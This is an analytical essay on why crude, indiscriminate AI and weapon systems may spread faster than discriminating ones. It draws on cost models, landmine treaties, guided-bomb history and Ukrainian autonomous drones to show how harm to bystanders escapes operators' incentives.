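# Why crude, indiscriminate AI systems may spread faster than discriminating ones

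## The argument and the costs behind it

Many AI systems act on what they detect. A drone's software picks out a vehicle and the drone dives at it, a mail filter deletes a message, or a software agent (a program that carries out tasks on someone's behalf) changes files on a company's server. Discrimination here means distinguishing what the system may act on from what it must spare, and acting on the difference. Builders can include this step or leave it out. A crude system lacks it or uses a very rough test. A landmine is an older example of a crude system, since it explodes whether a soldier or a child steps on it.

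The argument that crude systems may spread faster than discriminating ones rests on three claims. First, discrimination costs money, because someone has to collect examples, train and test a classifier (software that sorts cases into classes), and often fit each unit with better sensors or more computing power. Second, it mostly benefits outsiders, who neither buy nor run the system and so have no way to reward anyone for sparing them. Third, simple designs are easier to copy. In its strongest form, the argument is that the version most dangerous to bystanders is also the one that the largest number of people can afford and reproduce, so it reaches more people sooner, even if nobody intends to harm bystanders.

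Most of the argument about low cost and copying comes from writers on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Dawes, a human rights specialist, comes closest to making the full argument in *UN fails to agree on 'killer robot' ban* (2021). Dawes warns that market pressure could produce an autonomous Kalashnikov, cheap and almost impossible to contain, while the costly weapons of rich states carry "expensive ethical governors", software meant to limit civilian deaths. Dawes also worries that the costly weapons may make wars easier to start. *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons*, written by campaigners, adds that small armed drones need no rare materials and will reach the black market once major powers mass-produce them. The World Economic Forum's *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms* (2022) argues that once somebody has adapted commercial drone software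 to kill, nothing practical can stop the code from spreading, and governments can hope to control only the aircraft. Slashdot's *'Don't Fear the Robopocalypse'* quotes Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons, as saying that a reasonably competent programmer could build a crude one in a garage.

These are forecasts, and none of them measures how fast anything spread. They also conflate being cheap with being indiscriminate. A weapon can be cheap because it is small, slow or flimsy, in which case its spread is not evidence about discrimination. A fair test needs two versions of a system that differ mainly in how well they discriminate.

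*Assessing Autonomous Weapons as a Proliferation Risk*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, gives another reason for the word "may". It sorts autonomous weapons by sophistication and finds the biggest risk of proliferation, meaning spread to more holders, in the simplest ones, which people can make at home from commercial parts. It expects the most expensive to stay with the wealthiest states. This supports the claim. But the paper also holds that a low price is not enough, because a weapon spreads only if it gives the adopter some advantage over what is already available. In many areas, it finds, advanced conventional weapons are still better than both homemade and mid-priced autonomous systems.

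### Discrimination and accuracy

Accuracy means hitting the target the operator chose, whether or not the choice was right. *First Ukraine, Now Iran* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2026) describes how cheap accuracy has become. The Iranian Shahed-136 drone costs between $20,000 and $50,000, flies up to 2,000 kilometres and hits what its operators aim it at unless a defender shoots it down. Its guidance takes it to a point on a map but does not identify who is there.

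Operators have their own reason to want accuracy, since a miss wastes a drone, so buyers will pay for it. The spread of cheap, accurate weapons is therefore not evidence against the claim that crude, indiscriminate ones may spread faster. Discrimination is a different ability. In an interview with the Council on Foreign Relations, Scharre gives the example of telling whether a person in a combat zone is holding a rifle or a rake. Scharre thinks engineers could probably someday build machines that do this more reliably than people, which is the main argument in favour of such weapons. That argument does not establish whether buyers will pay for the ability.

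A mail filter shows how discrimination works and how it fails. The filter scores each message on how much it resembles junk and deletes those that score above a threshold. Deleting a genuine message is a false positive, and letting a junk message through is a false negative. Raising the threshold saves genuine mail but lets in more junk, and lowering it does the reverse. Suppose that at a given threshold the filter catches 95% of junk and wrongly deletes 2% of genuine mail. The share of deletions that are mistakes still depends on the base rate, which is the share of all messages that are junk. If 5,000 of 10,000 messages are junk, the filter deletes 4,750 of them and 100 genuine messages, so about one deletion in fifty is a mistake. If only 100 of the 10,000 are junk, the same filter deletes 95 of them and 198 genuine messages, so about two deletions in three are mistakes. A weapon that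 searches for a few fighters in a crowded city is like the filter in the second case, because few of the people it assesses are fighters.

A system that acts on everything it meets amounts to a filter with its threshold at the very bottom. It has no false negatives, and every innocent case is a false positive. Where a sensible person sets the threshold depends on who pays for which error. The owner of a mailbox pays for both. The operator of a weapon pays for the enemies it misses, while most of the false positives fall on other people. (Mass fraudsters are an odd exception, since the hours they spend on someone who never sends money are their own loss.)

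### What the operator weighs

The decision belongs to the operator, the person or organisation that decides to use a system and bears its running costs. Leaving conscience aside, an operator includes discrimination when

F/n + m < b + qS

The left side is the cost of the check per unit. F is the one-time cost of developing the check, n is the number of units that share this cost, and m is the marginal cost of adding the check to each further unit. The right side is what the operator gets back. The operator's own gain per unit is b, for instance ammunition saved or a customer kept. The chance that a crude unit brings a penalty is q, and S is the size of the penalty.

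Suppose F = $2 million, m = $50, b = $100 and qS = $20 (for example, a 1% chance of a $2,000 fine). At 10,000 units, the check costs $200 + $50 = $250 per unit and returns $120, so the operator leaves it out. At 100,000 units, it costs $20 + $50 = $70 per unit and still returns $120, so the operator includes it. The operator breaks even on the check at about 28,600 units.

The condition leaves out harm to people other than those who build, buy or run the system, which economists call an external cost. Suppose each crude unit does $500 of such harm. At 10,000 units, a check costing $250 would then be worth $100 to the operator and $500 to outsiders, and the operator would still leave it out. Harm to outsiders affects the operator's decision only as far as somebody can make the operator pay for it, through q and S. If the expected penalty equalled the harm, the operator would treat outsiders'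 losses as its own.

The condition therefore predicts crude systems only among small operators, who have few units to share the fixed cost, and operators who would gain little from the check themselves. If b were zero in the example, the check would not be worth including at any scale, because its marginal cost of $50 exceeds the expected penalty of $20. The argument that nobody can stop code from spreading also applies to careful code. If someone publishes a finished check, the next operator no longer has to pay F and compares $50 with $120, so even the operator with 10,000 units includes it.

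Operators differ most in b. In *Perils of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Proliferation* (2018; reposted by the blog Strategic Study India, 2018), Chertoff contrasts professional armies with terrorist groups. Armies need weapons that behave predictably under command, which Chertoff thought would limit their use of fully autonomous ones. Terrorist groups need not distinguish fighters from civilians and may want to kill indiscriminately, in which case b is negative. In an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in October 2025, Scharre described a similar caution among senior US officers, who want people in control because machines sometimes get things wrong and because nobody can test in advance against what an enemy will do. This caution can give outsiders some protection, even though it does not come from concern for them.

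A different sum faces someone who gets hold of a system that already has a check and can take it out. Write R for the one-off cost of removing it. Removal pays when

R/n + b + qS < m

The holder pays for the removal, gives up the check's benefit, takes on the risk of a penalty, and saves the running cost. An operator with the earlier figures would keep the check even if removal were free, since $120 is more than $50. Another holder might have 100 copies, a removal cost of $1,000 and an expected penalty of $5 per copy. If the check blocks uses worth $30 per copy to this holder, b is −$30. The left side is then $10 − $30 + $5 = −$15, and the holder removes the check. F is not in this sum because the original developer has already spent it. A company's investment in a check, however large, does not by itself give the next holder a reason to keep it. If the first person to remove the check passes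 on the altered version, R is close to zero for everyone after.

### Why one version spreads

The condition describes one operator's choice. Three older bodies of work are relevant to the separate question of why a whole population of users ends up with the crude version.

Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist, argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the classic text in security economics, that security problems arise wherever the party who could protect a system is not the one who suffers when protection fails. His evidence was cash machine fraud. In the United States, a bank that disputed a customer's complaint had to prove the customer wrong, whereas in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the burden of proof was on the customer. Banks in those three countries grew careless, which led to epidemics of fraud. American banks suffered much less fraud while spending less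 on security, because they spent the money better. The comparison cannot rule out other differences between the countries, but it suggests that making the party in control bear the loss can make care cheaper and more common.

Anderson illustrated the problem of harm to strangers with the economist Hal Varian's observation that computer users might happily pay $100 for software to protect themselves, but hardly $1 to stop attackers from using their machines to flood Amazon's website with traffic. Anderson also explained why even buyers who want quality may not get it. When they cannot tell good products from bad, they will not pay extra for the good ones, and sellers of good products leave the market. By the same reasoning, an operator who wants a careful AI system but cannot test a supplier's promise may end up with a crude one.

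Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, a review by more than a hundred experts, apply the same reasoning to general-purpose AI. They write that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, and that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. In the operator's condition, hard-to-trace harm means a small q. The report gives the example of a system that lets people create sexual images of someone without consent. The victim suffers psychological and social harm that is not counted in the cost of developing the product, which the report calls a typical market failure. Competition may make this failure worse, because a firm that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor. Uncertainty about liability may also make it worse, because responsibility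 is split among model developers, application builders, deployers and users, and it is therefore unclear how well existing law will work.

Bengio and colleagues describe this pattern of incentives mostly in tentative terms, and they do not measure how much safety work firms leave undone. They also report that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, though evidence on how well these work over the long term is still limited. Military rivalry adds similar pressure. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, had asked how the United States should respond if its competitors' machines make bad decisions but make them faster.

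Most of the literature on simplicity is about software. In *The Rise of Worse is Better*, the Lisp programmer Richard Gabriel tried to explain why the Unix operating system and the C language had spread at the expense of designs he thought better. He summarized the Unix school's view as "slightly better to be simple than correct". In one of his examples, a program asks the operating system for a lengthy operation and is interrupted halfway. The correct solution was for the system to back out cleanly and resume. Unix sometimes just returned an error code and left the programmer to try again. This kept the system small and easy to move to other machines, including the slower half of all computers, so it spread widely.

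People who borrow Gabriel's slogan "worse is better" tend to drop his condition that the simple version has to be "basically good". Unix and C gave users perhaps 50% to 80% of what they wanted, and once enough people depended on them, there was pressure to improve them to 90%. His evidence is two famous cases, alongside a description of the Unix school that he admits is a caricature, so it shows that a simple design can win but not how often. His account of later improvement also applies poorly to crude AI systems. Unix improved because the people who put up with its faults were its users, who could complain, fix the code or leave. Bystanders harmed by a crude AI system are not its users, and nothing in Gabriel's account would lead anyone to improve the system on their behalf.

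The political scientist Michael Horowitz argued in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that the spread of a new way of fighting depends on how much money it takes and how much an organisation must change to use it. Aircraft carriers require a great deal of money and organisational change. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed, as Horowitz recounts in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). There he expected military AI to spread more easily in some respects, because a finished algorithm is only software and technologies with commercial uses spread faster than purely military ones. He also noted that leading militaries will need trained staff to check the quality and reliability of their AI. Discrimination therefore takes people and procedures as well as money, and an adopter who does without it avoids those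 demands.

Horowitz's contrasting case is suicide bombing. It needs little money, and al-Qaeda adopted it. The Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, which were older and already successful with their own methods, did not. Horowitz attributes this to how much they would have had to change.

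## Two earlier weapons: landmines and guided bombs

An antipersonnel mine has a crude trigger that sets it off whenever enough weight presses on it. An anti-tank mine works the same way but needs more weight, so most people can walk over it unharmed. A weight threshold can therefore distinguish a tank from a pedestrian, but not a soldier from a farmer of the same weight, and a threshold low enough to catch every soldier also catches many children. The US National Academies' *Alternative Technologies to Replace Antipersonnel Landmines* (2001) describes newer triggers that respond to ground vibration or magnetism, but those also detect only that something is near.

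Mines cost far less to lay than to clear. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group, puts the cost of making one at around $1. A 1996 talk on the website Fourmilab put the cost of buying and laying one at about $5 and the cost of removing it at $500 to $1,000, which is 100 to 200 times as much. Cambodia was near the top of that range because many mines there lie under rice paddies. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC 1994) also reported clearance costs approaching $1,000 per mine in some areas. These figures are old and rough, but no plausible error would close the gap, and the army that laid a mine seldom pays to clear it.

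*Landmine Monitor*, a survey by the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, counts victims each year. It recorded 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, 10% more than in 2024, according to *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) by MAG, a British mine clearance charity. About 84% of the victims were civilians, and half of all victims were children, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). The count includes casualties from unexploded shells and bombs, and armies often conceal their own losses, so 84% is not an error rate for mines alone.

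The share is so high partly because of timing. Syria had 1,602 casualties in 2025, over 50% more than the year before, because civilians were going home after the fall of the Assad government. While an army is trying to cross a minefield, many of the people who step on a mine are soldiers. After the army has gone, almost every detonation is a false positive, just as a mail filter's catches are mostly mistakes when there is little junk to catch. The ICRC observed in 1994 that the mines left behind automatically become indiscriminate once the military target moves away.

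### Mines that expire

Engineers tried to solve the timing problem with mines that stop working. A self-destructing mine blows itself up after a set period. A self-deactivating mine stops working when a part it needs, such as a battery, runs out. Experts at a 1993 ICRC meeting in Montreux preferred self-destruction because it leaves no explosive in the ground and the explosions warn people living nearby. A deactivated mine looks just like a live one, so someone still has to clear it.

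The rules for such mines are in *Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), part of the UN convention under which governments now discuss autonomous weapons. Its Technical Annex requires both mechanisms in antipersonnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still function as a mine after 120 days. If 1,000 of 10,000 mines fail to self-destruct, the second mechanism must therefore disable at least 990 of them.

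Mines laid by hand must meet the same standard, with a large exception. An army may use mines that never expire if it fences and marks the area, posts soldiers to keep civilians out, and clears the mines before it leaves. The army then pays for the fence and guards to protect civilians, because the mine cannot distinguish them from soldiers. States could also delay compliance for up to nine years for mines they already had.

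Sources disagree about how well the mechanisms work. The charity Humanity & Inclusion cites American tests of the Gator, an air-dropped mine system, with failure rates of 6% to 21%, and compares them with the limit of 0.1%, which applies to the two mechanisms together. If the tests counted only mines that failed to blow themselves up, the rates should be compared with the 10% limit, which some of them would meet. The US State Department has reported that self-destruction never failed in more than 67,000 tests. The two sets of results can hardly cover the same mines and use the same definition of failure.

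The price of self-destructing mines is also uncertain. The Montreux experts called them "sophisticated and at present expensive", without giving a figure, and expected mass production to make them much cheaper. The South African newspaper Mail & Guardian described them as the more costly kind, affordable for richer nations. An ordinary mine costs so little that even an inexpensive mechanism adds a large percentage to its price. For example, a $10 fuse (an invented figure) would triple the price of a $5 mine.

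Undetectable mines are a cleaner test of the argument about crude systems, because the precaution they lacked was inexpensive. Manufacturers had begun making mines entirely of plastic, which metal detectors cannot find. Plastic was cheap, easy to work with and did not corrode. According to the Montreux experts, adding a metal ring would have cost very little, and being undetectable gave armies little if any military advantage. Many manufacturers still left the ring out. It would have helped deminers and villagers years later, who were not the buyers. Amended Protocol II eventually required every antipersonnel mine to give a signal at least as strong as that from 8 grams of iron.

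The United States, which had the richest army, also adopted self-destructing mines on the largest scale. Human Rights Watch's *U.S. Antipersonnel Mine Types* lists about ten million self-destructing and five million ordinary mines in the American stockpile in the late 1990s. American forces used about 118,000 mines in the 1991 Gulf War, all of them self-destructing, according to *lessons learned using landmines in war with iraq* by POGO, a Washington watchdog group. The reasons were partly humanitarian. Kozaryn (1996), in *DoD Plans to Use Self-Destructing Land Mines*, quotes William Perry, then defence secretary, on innocent people blown up years after the battles are over. But self-destruction also has a military advantage because, as the National Academies point out, it lets commanders decide how long an obstacle lasts. This matters to an army that expects to advance, since its own minefields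 could block its way.

Other armies had different needs. Human Rights Watch (2004) argued that poorer armies and rebel groups could not afford self-destructing mines, lacked the means to scatter them, and probably preferred mines that lasted. States guarding a long border made a similar case for permanent mines. For such operators the benefit of expiry (b in the operator's condition) is negative, so a lower price alone would not persuade them. Human Rights Watch was campaigning for a total ban and offers no survey of what armies wanted, but one episode supports its argument. In late 1994 the United States and Britain tried to persuade other governments to replace ordinary mines with self-destructing ones, and the initiative failed within months because too few governments backed it.

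Mines that expire after a few weeks are still triggered by pressure, so a child who steps on one before then sets it off just as a soldier would. The time limit rests on the rough assumption that whoever comes along in those weeks is a soldier. Human Rights Watch adds that aircraft and artillery can scatter thousands of mines in minutes, with no accurate map and no fence, and that armies may lay more mines, or lay them repeatedly, because each one lasts a shorter time. It quotes retired officers from about a dozen countries who expected such strikes to cause far more civilian casualties than conventional minefields. The main wartime trial, in 1991, did little to test that forecast. *Military Operations* (2002), by the GAO, the auditors of the US Congress, found that the effect of the mines used that year was unknown.

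Human Rights Watch expects clearing mines that expire to take about as much time and money as clearing any other minefield, because deminers cannot tell a dead mine from a live one. Even an army that had to pay to clear its own mines would therefore save little by choosing ones that expire. The main benefit of expiry is that fewer people die between the end of the fighting and the arrival of the deminers, but the people it protects have no say in which mines the army buys.

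### The ban and the withdrawals

Campaigners concluded that the advanced mines were a distraction. The experts at Montreux had already noted that a partial restriction is harder to police than a total ban, because inspectors have to know what is inside the fuse. Countries that owned only ordinary mines also refused to give them up while richer countries kept advanced ones. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty therefore prohibits both kinds. Its members promise never to use, make, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines, to destroy their stocks within four years, and to clear their land within ten. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), 122 countries signed the treaty in Ottawa in December 1997.

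Before the treaty, the world made five to ten million antipersonnel mines a year, and at least 78 producers in 44 countries had manufactured them, by the ICRC's count. When the treaty had 151 members, Reaching Critical Will reported that at least 38 countries had stopped production and that trade had almost halted. By 2026, 94 countries had finished destroying their stockpiles, more than 55 million mines in all. The number of states with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024. (MAG's current figure of at least 65 includes suspected contamination and areas that are not states.)

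Some of this decline might have happened without the ban. Governments that expect no invasion can easily give up mines, and the treaty's early members included many of them. The behaviour of countries outside the treaty is better evidence that the ban mattered. The United States, Russia and China never joined, yet according to Global Rift even the major holdouts largely avoided using antipersonnel mines for years. No court could punish them, so the likely penalty was disgrace. A ban without exceptions made them easier to shame, because nobody had to argue about failure rates.

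After Russia invaded Ukraine, nearby states came to see landmines as more useful. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland began leaving the treaty in 2025, and the last withdrawal, Poland's, took effect on 20 February 2026. They cited the "security situation in our region", ABC News reports. In a joint statement in March 2025, the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states had said that the military threat to NATO countries bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, and that their forces needed more freedom to choose how to defend the alliance's eastern flank. Russia, which the treaty does not bind, was already using mines on a large scale. Ukraine's foreign ministry says this gave the aggressor "an asymmetric advantage".

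Ukraine has declared the treaty suspended for the duration of the war. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and even a formal withdrawal can't take effect while the withdrawing country is at war. *Landmine Monitor* found that Ukraine, too, had used antipersonnel mines.

Production is now returning to Europe. Poland and Finland plan to make millions of antipersonnel mines, according to Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026). The treaty still has 162 members, since Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga have joined. *Landmine Monitor* found new use by Russia, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran, and by armed groups in twelve countries. Homemade mines are also becoming more common, according to MAG. These are the crudest mines, and a treaty that closes factories does little to limit them.

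Unlike an invader or a departing army, a country that mines its own border endangers its own voters and will have to clear the land itself. It therefore bears some of the harm and cleanup that the others leave to someone else, which gives it a reason to build fences and keep maps. That reason weakens if fighting moves across the minefield, and Amended Protocol II excuses an army from maintaining the fence when enemy action makes that impossible.

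### Why guided bombs spread

Guided bombs were adopted much more easily because the air force that paid for them also got most of the benefit. With a laser-guided bomb, an aircrew or a soldier on the ground shines a laser at the target, and a sensor in the bomb's nose steers its fins towards the reflected light, which makes the bomb accurate but does not enable it to discriminate between targets.

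The best-known demonstration was the Thanh Hoa bridge in North Vietnam, which carried a road and a railway south towards the fighting. On two days in April 1965, dozens of American fighter-bombers struck it with hundreds of 750-pound bombs and some small guided missiles, but it stayed standing. Over the next several years, the Americans flew about 870 sorties (flights by single aircraft) against it and lost eleven aircraft without bringing it down. On 13 May 1972, fourteen F-4 Phantoms carrying laser-guided bombs knocked a span off its support, and no aircraft were lost.

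Guidance was not the only difference. Some of the guided bombs weighed 3,000 pounds, four times as much as the bombs of 1965, and seven years of attacks had probably weakened the bridge. The North Vietnamese also began repairing it, and American aircraft had to return several times that year. But heavier bombs alone cannot plausibly explain the drop from hundreds of sorties to fourteen.

A little arithmetic shows where the saving comes from. Air forces describe accuracy by the circular error probable, or CEP, the radius of the circle within which half the bombs land. If misses scatter evenly around the target in a bell-shaped pattern, the chance that one bomb lands within a distance r of it is

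p = 1 − 2^(−(r/CEP)²)

Suppose a bomb has to land within 10 metres of a target to destroy it. With a CEP of 100 metres, each bomb has about a 0.7% chance of doing so, and an air force needs 333 bombs for a 90% chance of at least one hit. With a CEP of 10 metres, each bomb has a 50% chance, and four are enough. Reducing the error by a factor of ten reduces the number of bombs by a factor of about 80, because the chance of a hit depends on the area over which the bombs scatter.

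The US Air Force has put the cost of a JDAM kit, which bolts onto an ordinary bomb and steers it to satellite-navigation coordinates, at about $22,000 in 2007 dollars. If each bomb costs $3,000, the 333 unguided bombs cost about $1 million and the four guided ones $100,000, not counting fuel, aircraft and crews. In the operator's condition, b is far larger than the cost of the kit, so the air force buys it even without a penalty or any concern for bystanders.

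Even so, the change took three decades. Guided weapons made up well under 1% of the bombs that American aircraft dropped in the Vietnam War, and only about 8% in the Gulf War of 1991. The share rose to roughly 30% in Kosovo in 1999, nearly 60% in Afghanistan in 2001–2002 and 68% in the invasion of Iraq in 2003. In the air war against Islamic State after 2014, nearly every bomb was guided. Laser guidance had needed clear skies and specially equipped aircraft, and in April 1972 cloud over Thanh Hoa kept crews from using their laser-guided bombs. Satellite guidance, first used in combat over Kosovo, worked through cloud, and the JDAM satellite-guidance kit cost less than half the Air Force's $40,000 ceiling.

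### Accuracy and civilian deaths

For any one target, better accuracy almost certainly reduces the harm to bystanders. In the example above, half of the 333 unguided bombs, about 166, land more than 100 metres from the target and explode among whatever surrounds it. Barring a malfunction, none of the four guided bombs lands that far away. The air force wants accuracy so that it can use fewer bombs, and the protection of bystanders is a by-product.

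The effect of guidance is harder to judge by comparing whole wars, because the choice of targets changes along with the weapons. Human Rights Watch estimated that bombing directly killed no more than about 2,500 to 3,000 Iraqi civilians in 1991, and about 500 civilians in Yugoslavia in 1999. The total fell as the guided share rose, but American aircraft dropped about 227,000 munitions in 1991 and NATO dropped only about 23,000 in 1999. There were therefore 11 to 13 civilian deaths per thousand munitions in 1991 and about 22 in 1999. Many of the 1991 bombs fell on soldiers dug into the desert, while NATO struck towns, bridges and moving vehicles in a populated country, so the difference is weak evidence about guidance itself. Still, a larger guided share does not necessarily make the average bomb less deadly to civilians.

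A comparison within a single war is more useful. *Off Target* (2003), Human Rights Watch's investigation of the invasion of Iraq, found that planned air strikes on fixed targets seemed to have caused few civilian casualties. American aircraft also made fifty strikes on Iraqi leaders, often locating them by their satellite phones, which gave a position only to within about 100 metres. In a city, that area can cover many houses. None of the fifty strikes killed its intended target, and the four that investigators examined on the ground had killed 42 civilians. The aircraft and guided bombs were much the same in both kinds of attack, but the attackers knew less about who was at the aim point when they targeted leaders.

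Some of the worst errors came from bombs that hit the buildings they were aimed at. On 13 February 1991, two laser-guided bombs pierced the roof of a bunker in the Amiriyah district of Baghdad. American planners believed it was a military command post, but civilians were sheltering inside, and more than 400 died. On 7 May 1999, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade with five satellite-guided bombs, killing three people. The CIA had been looking for a Yugoslav arms agency and had chosen the wrong building. Less accurate bombs might have done less harm in both cases.

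Errors of this kind persisted after nearly all bombs had become guided. For *The Uncounted* (2017), Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of air strikes in northern Iraq and found that one in five of the coalition strikes they identified had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. In about half of those cases they found no Islamic State target nearby. Their sample came from a few heavily bombed areas, so the rate may not hold for the whole campaign. The gap between their count and the official one also suggests that an air force can be unaware of its false positives, since destroying a wrongly chosen house looks like a success from the air, while a bridge that was missed is visibly still standing.

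Accurate weapons can also lead commanders to attack targets they would otherwise have left alone. Few would drop hundreds of unguided bombs to hit one office in a crowded street, but two guided bombs may seem acceptable. Nobody knows how many strikes happen only for this reason, because nobody can observe the same war fought without guided bombs. But commanders have sometimes held back because hitting the wrong building would have consequences for them. After television crews filmed the bodies at Amiriyah, senior American commanders began reviewing proposed targets in Baghdad themselves, and strikes on the centre of the city nearly stopped, even though the bombs were as accurate as before.

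## Drones that choose their own targets in Ukraine

In Ukraine, both armies now put guidance on aircraft that cost a few hundred dollars. Most are FPV (first-person-view) drones, which a pilot steers using video from an onboard camera, usually straight into the target. The pilot needs a radio link, and both sides jam radio signals. Much of the AI on these drones is meant to finish an attack after the link fails, and in a few cases it also picks the target.

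People use the word "autonomous" for four different tasks. Navigation brings a drone to an area without a pilot or satellite signals, for example by comparing the ground below with stored pictures. Lock-on keeps the drone pointed at a target a person has picked on the screen. Recognition sorts what the camera sees into classes such as tank, truck or person. The fourth task is deciding whether the drone may attack a particular tank, truck or person, and only this is discrimination in the full sense. Gerald Mako, a Cambridge researcher, argues in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) that the law of war requires human judgement on whether a target is military, whether the harm to civilians would be disproportionate, and what precautions to take.

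Navigation and target lock-on are cheap and common. Software recognises vehicles well enough for combat, at an average range of about one kilometre. Both armies have tried letting software choose targets, but on a small scale.

### What a guidance module is worth

The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, makes a lock-on module that costs roughly $70, according to the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*. The pilot clicks on an object while the video still works, and the drone keeps flying at it after jamming cuts the connection. Simpler lock-on systems follow a patch of pixels in the video and can lose a vehicle that drives into shadow or under trees. The company's software recognises the object itself and keeps tracking it. Its founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, says that in early results, the share of one brigade's drones that hit their targets rose from 20% to 80%.

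The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, heard much the same in dozens of interviews with manufacturers and Ukrainian officers. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* puts the success rate at 10–20% for manually controlled drones and 70–80% for drones that steer themselves on the final approach. Units that had needed eight or nine drones per target could often use just one or two. None of these figures comes from a controlled trial, and the people who supplied them include sellers of the technology. CSIS also notes that the strikes are not very precise, since Ukrainian forces expect a hit within a "reasonable radius" rather than on a specific point.

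The module is a bargain even if its sellers greatly exaggerate its performance. Suppose a drone costs $500 (an invented but plausible price) and hits 20% of the time. Each hit then takes five drones on average and costs $2,500. With a $70 module and an 80% hit rate, a hit costs about $710. The module would pay for itself if it raised the hit rate to just 23%. It also saves on training, because soldiers can learn to use such a drone in half an hour to a day.

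Lock-on therefore spread quickly. In 2024 Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about half a percent of the nearly two million drones the country built that year. By the autumn of 2025 the Kyiv Independent described AI as fairly standard on FPV drones, mostly in the form of lock-on. Air forces took three decades to make the same change with guided bombs, but both changes happened because the buyer benefits. Bystanders benefit a little too, since a drone that loses contact with its pilot may otherwise crash near them.

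Russia has also put crude targeting software on its cheapest strike drones. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) traces the Molniya, a foam and plywood aircraft, from volunteers' garages to government-funded mass production. Every mass-produced version has lock-on software, which follows a moving object that stands out from its background but cannot distinguish an armoured vehicle from a bus. The older Lancet drone costs about $50,000, and its maker has reportedly retrained its software on more and better pictures so that it can aim at the weak points of many kinds of vehicle. In September 2025 Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s and 400 Lancets.

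Russia was probably still spending more on the refined Lancets than on the crude Molniyas that seem to outnumber them. At these prices the Lancets cost about $20 million. The Molniyas cost at most $11 million, even at $5,000 each, the price of a version with better optics and a satellite link (the first ones cost about $300). Bondar concludes that expensive, sophisticated drones struggle against simpler ones that are reliable enough, but the comparison has little to do with discrimination. The Lancet's better recognition helps it destroy the vehicle its operator chose, and a person normally chooses the target with either drone.

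### Telling a soldier from a civilian

Kateryna Bondar, the CSIS fellow who wrote the study of Russian drones, told the Kyiv Independent that the software on Ukrainian drones can tell a tank from a human but not much more. She said that distinguishing between a Russian soldier and a Ukrainian one, or "even a soldier and a civilian, has not been solved".

As with the mail filter, even a good solution would make many mistakes where soldiers are few. Suppose a drone sees 1,000 people, of whom 50 are combatants, and its classifier is right about 95% of the combatants and 95% of the civilians. (These numbers are only an illustration.) On average it flags 47.5 combatants and 47.5 civilians, so half the people it would attack are civilians. If it spares 99% of civilians and still catches 95% of combatants, it flags 9.5 civilians, who make up about 17% of the total. In general,

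civilian share of those flagged = f(1 − π) / [f(1 − π) + tπ]

where π is the share of combatants among the people seen, t is the share of combatants the classifier catches, and f is the share of civilians it wrongly flags. To bring the civilian share down to 1% in this example, f would have to fall to about 0.05%, or one civilian in 2,000.

The result depends heavily on where the weapon is used. If 900 of the 1,000 people are combatants, the original classifier flags 855 of them and only five civilians, who make up well under 1% of those flagged. The same software could therefore do well in trials at the front and badly in a town twenty kilometres behind it. People who live in the town also face the risk repeatedly. If a drone looks at the same woman once a day, with a 5% chance of misjudging her each time, it has a 51% chance of misjudging her at least once in two weeks. This assumes the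 errors are independent, but in practice they would probably cluster, so that someone who carries a long tool to work is flagged many times while a neighbour is never flagged.

Closing the gap would require spending on several things, starting with better cameras. Ukraine has collected an enormous amount of footage since 2022, but Bondar says most of it comes from cheap analogue cameras. Top-quality cameras, such as those on the American V-BAT, a reconnaissance drone that costs about a million dollars, rarely reach Ukraine, largely because of the price. An army that uses up hundreds of drones a day won't put such a camera on each of them.

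Computing power is another limit, because a drone that has lost its link has only the computer it carries. Ukrainian developers therefore train small models that run on small, cheap chips, often starting from free software. These models suit tasks such as following a truck, but judging from a moving aircraft whether a man is holding a weapon, or has just dropped one, is much harder.

Training also requires correctly labelled pictures, and the Ukrainian state has taken on part of that fixed cost. Its defence technology agency, Brave1, said in June 2026 that more than 100 companies could use real combat footage to train software for hunting enemy drones. An army collects pictures of enemy equipment as it fights. But no commander needs pictures of farmers, medics and families on the move to win a battle, and somebody would probably have to gather them separately, from the right height and in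 every season.

Testing also takes more work as the standard rises. As a statistical rule of thumb, a tester who sees no mistakes in n independent trials can be 95% confident that the system's true error rate is below 3/n. To show that a drone wrongly flags fewer than one civilian in 2,000, a tester would need to try it on about 6,000 civilians without a mistake, and would have to start again for winter clothing, dusk or a different camera. Andriy Chulyk, a co-founder of the drone guidance company Sine Engineering, told the Kyiv Independent that Tesla, with colossal resources, had worked on self-driving for ten years and still had no product that a person could be sure of.

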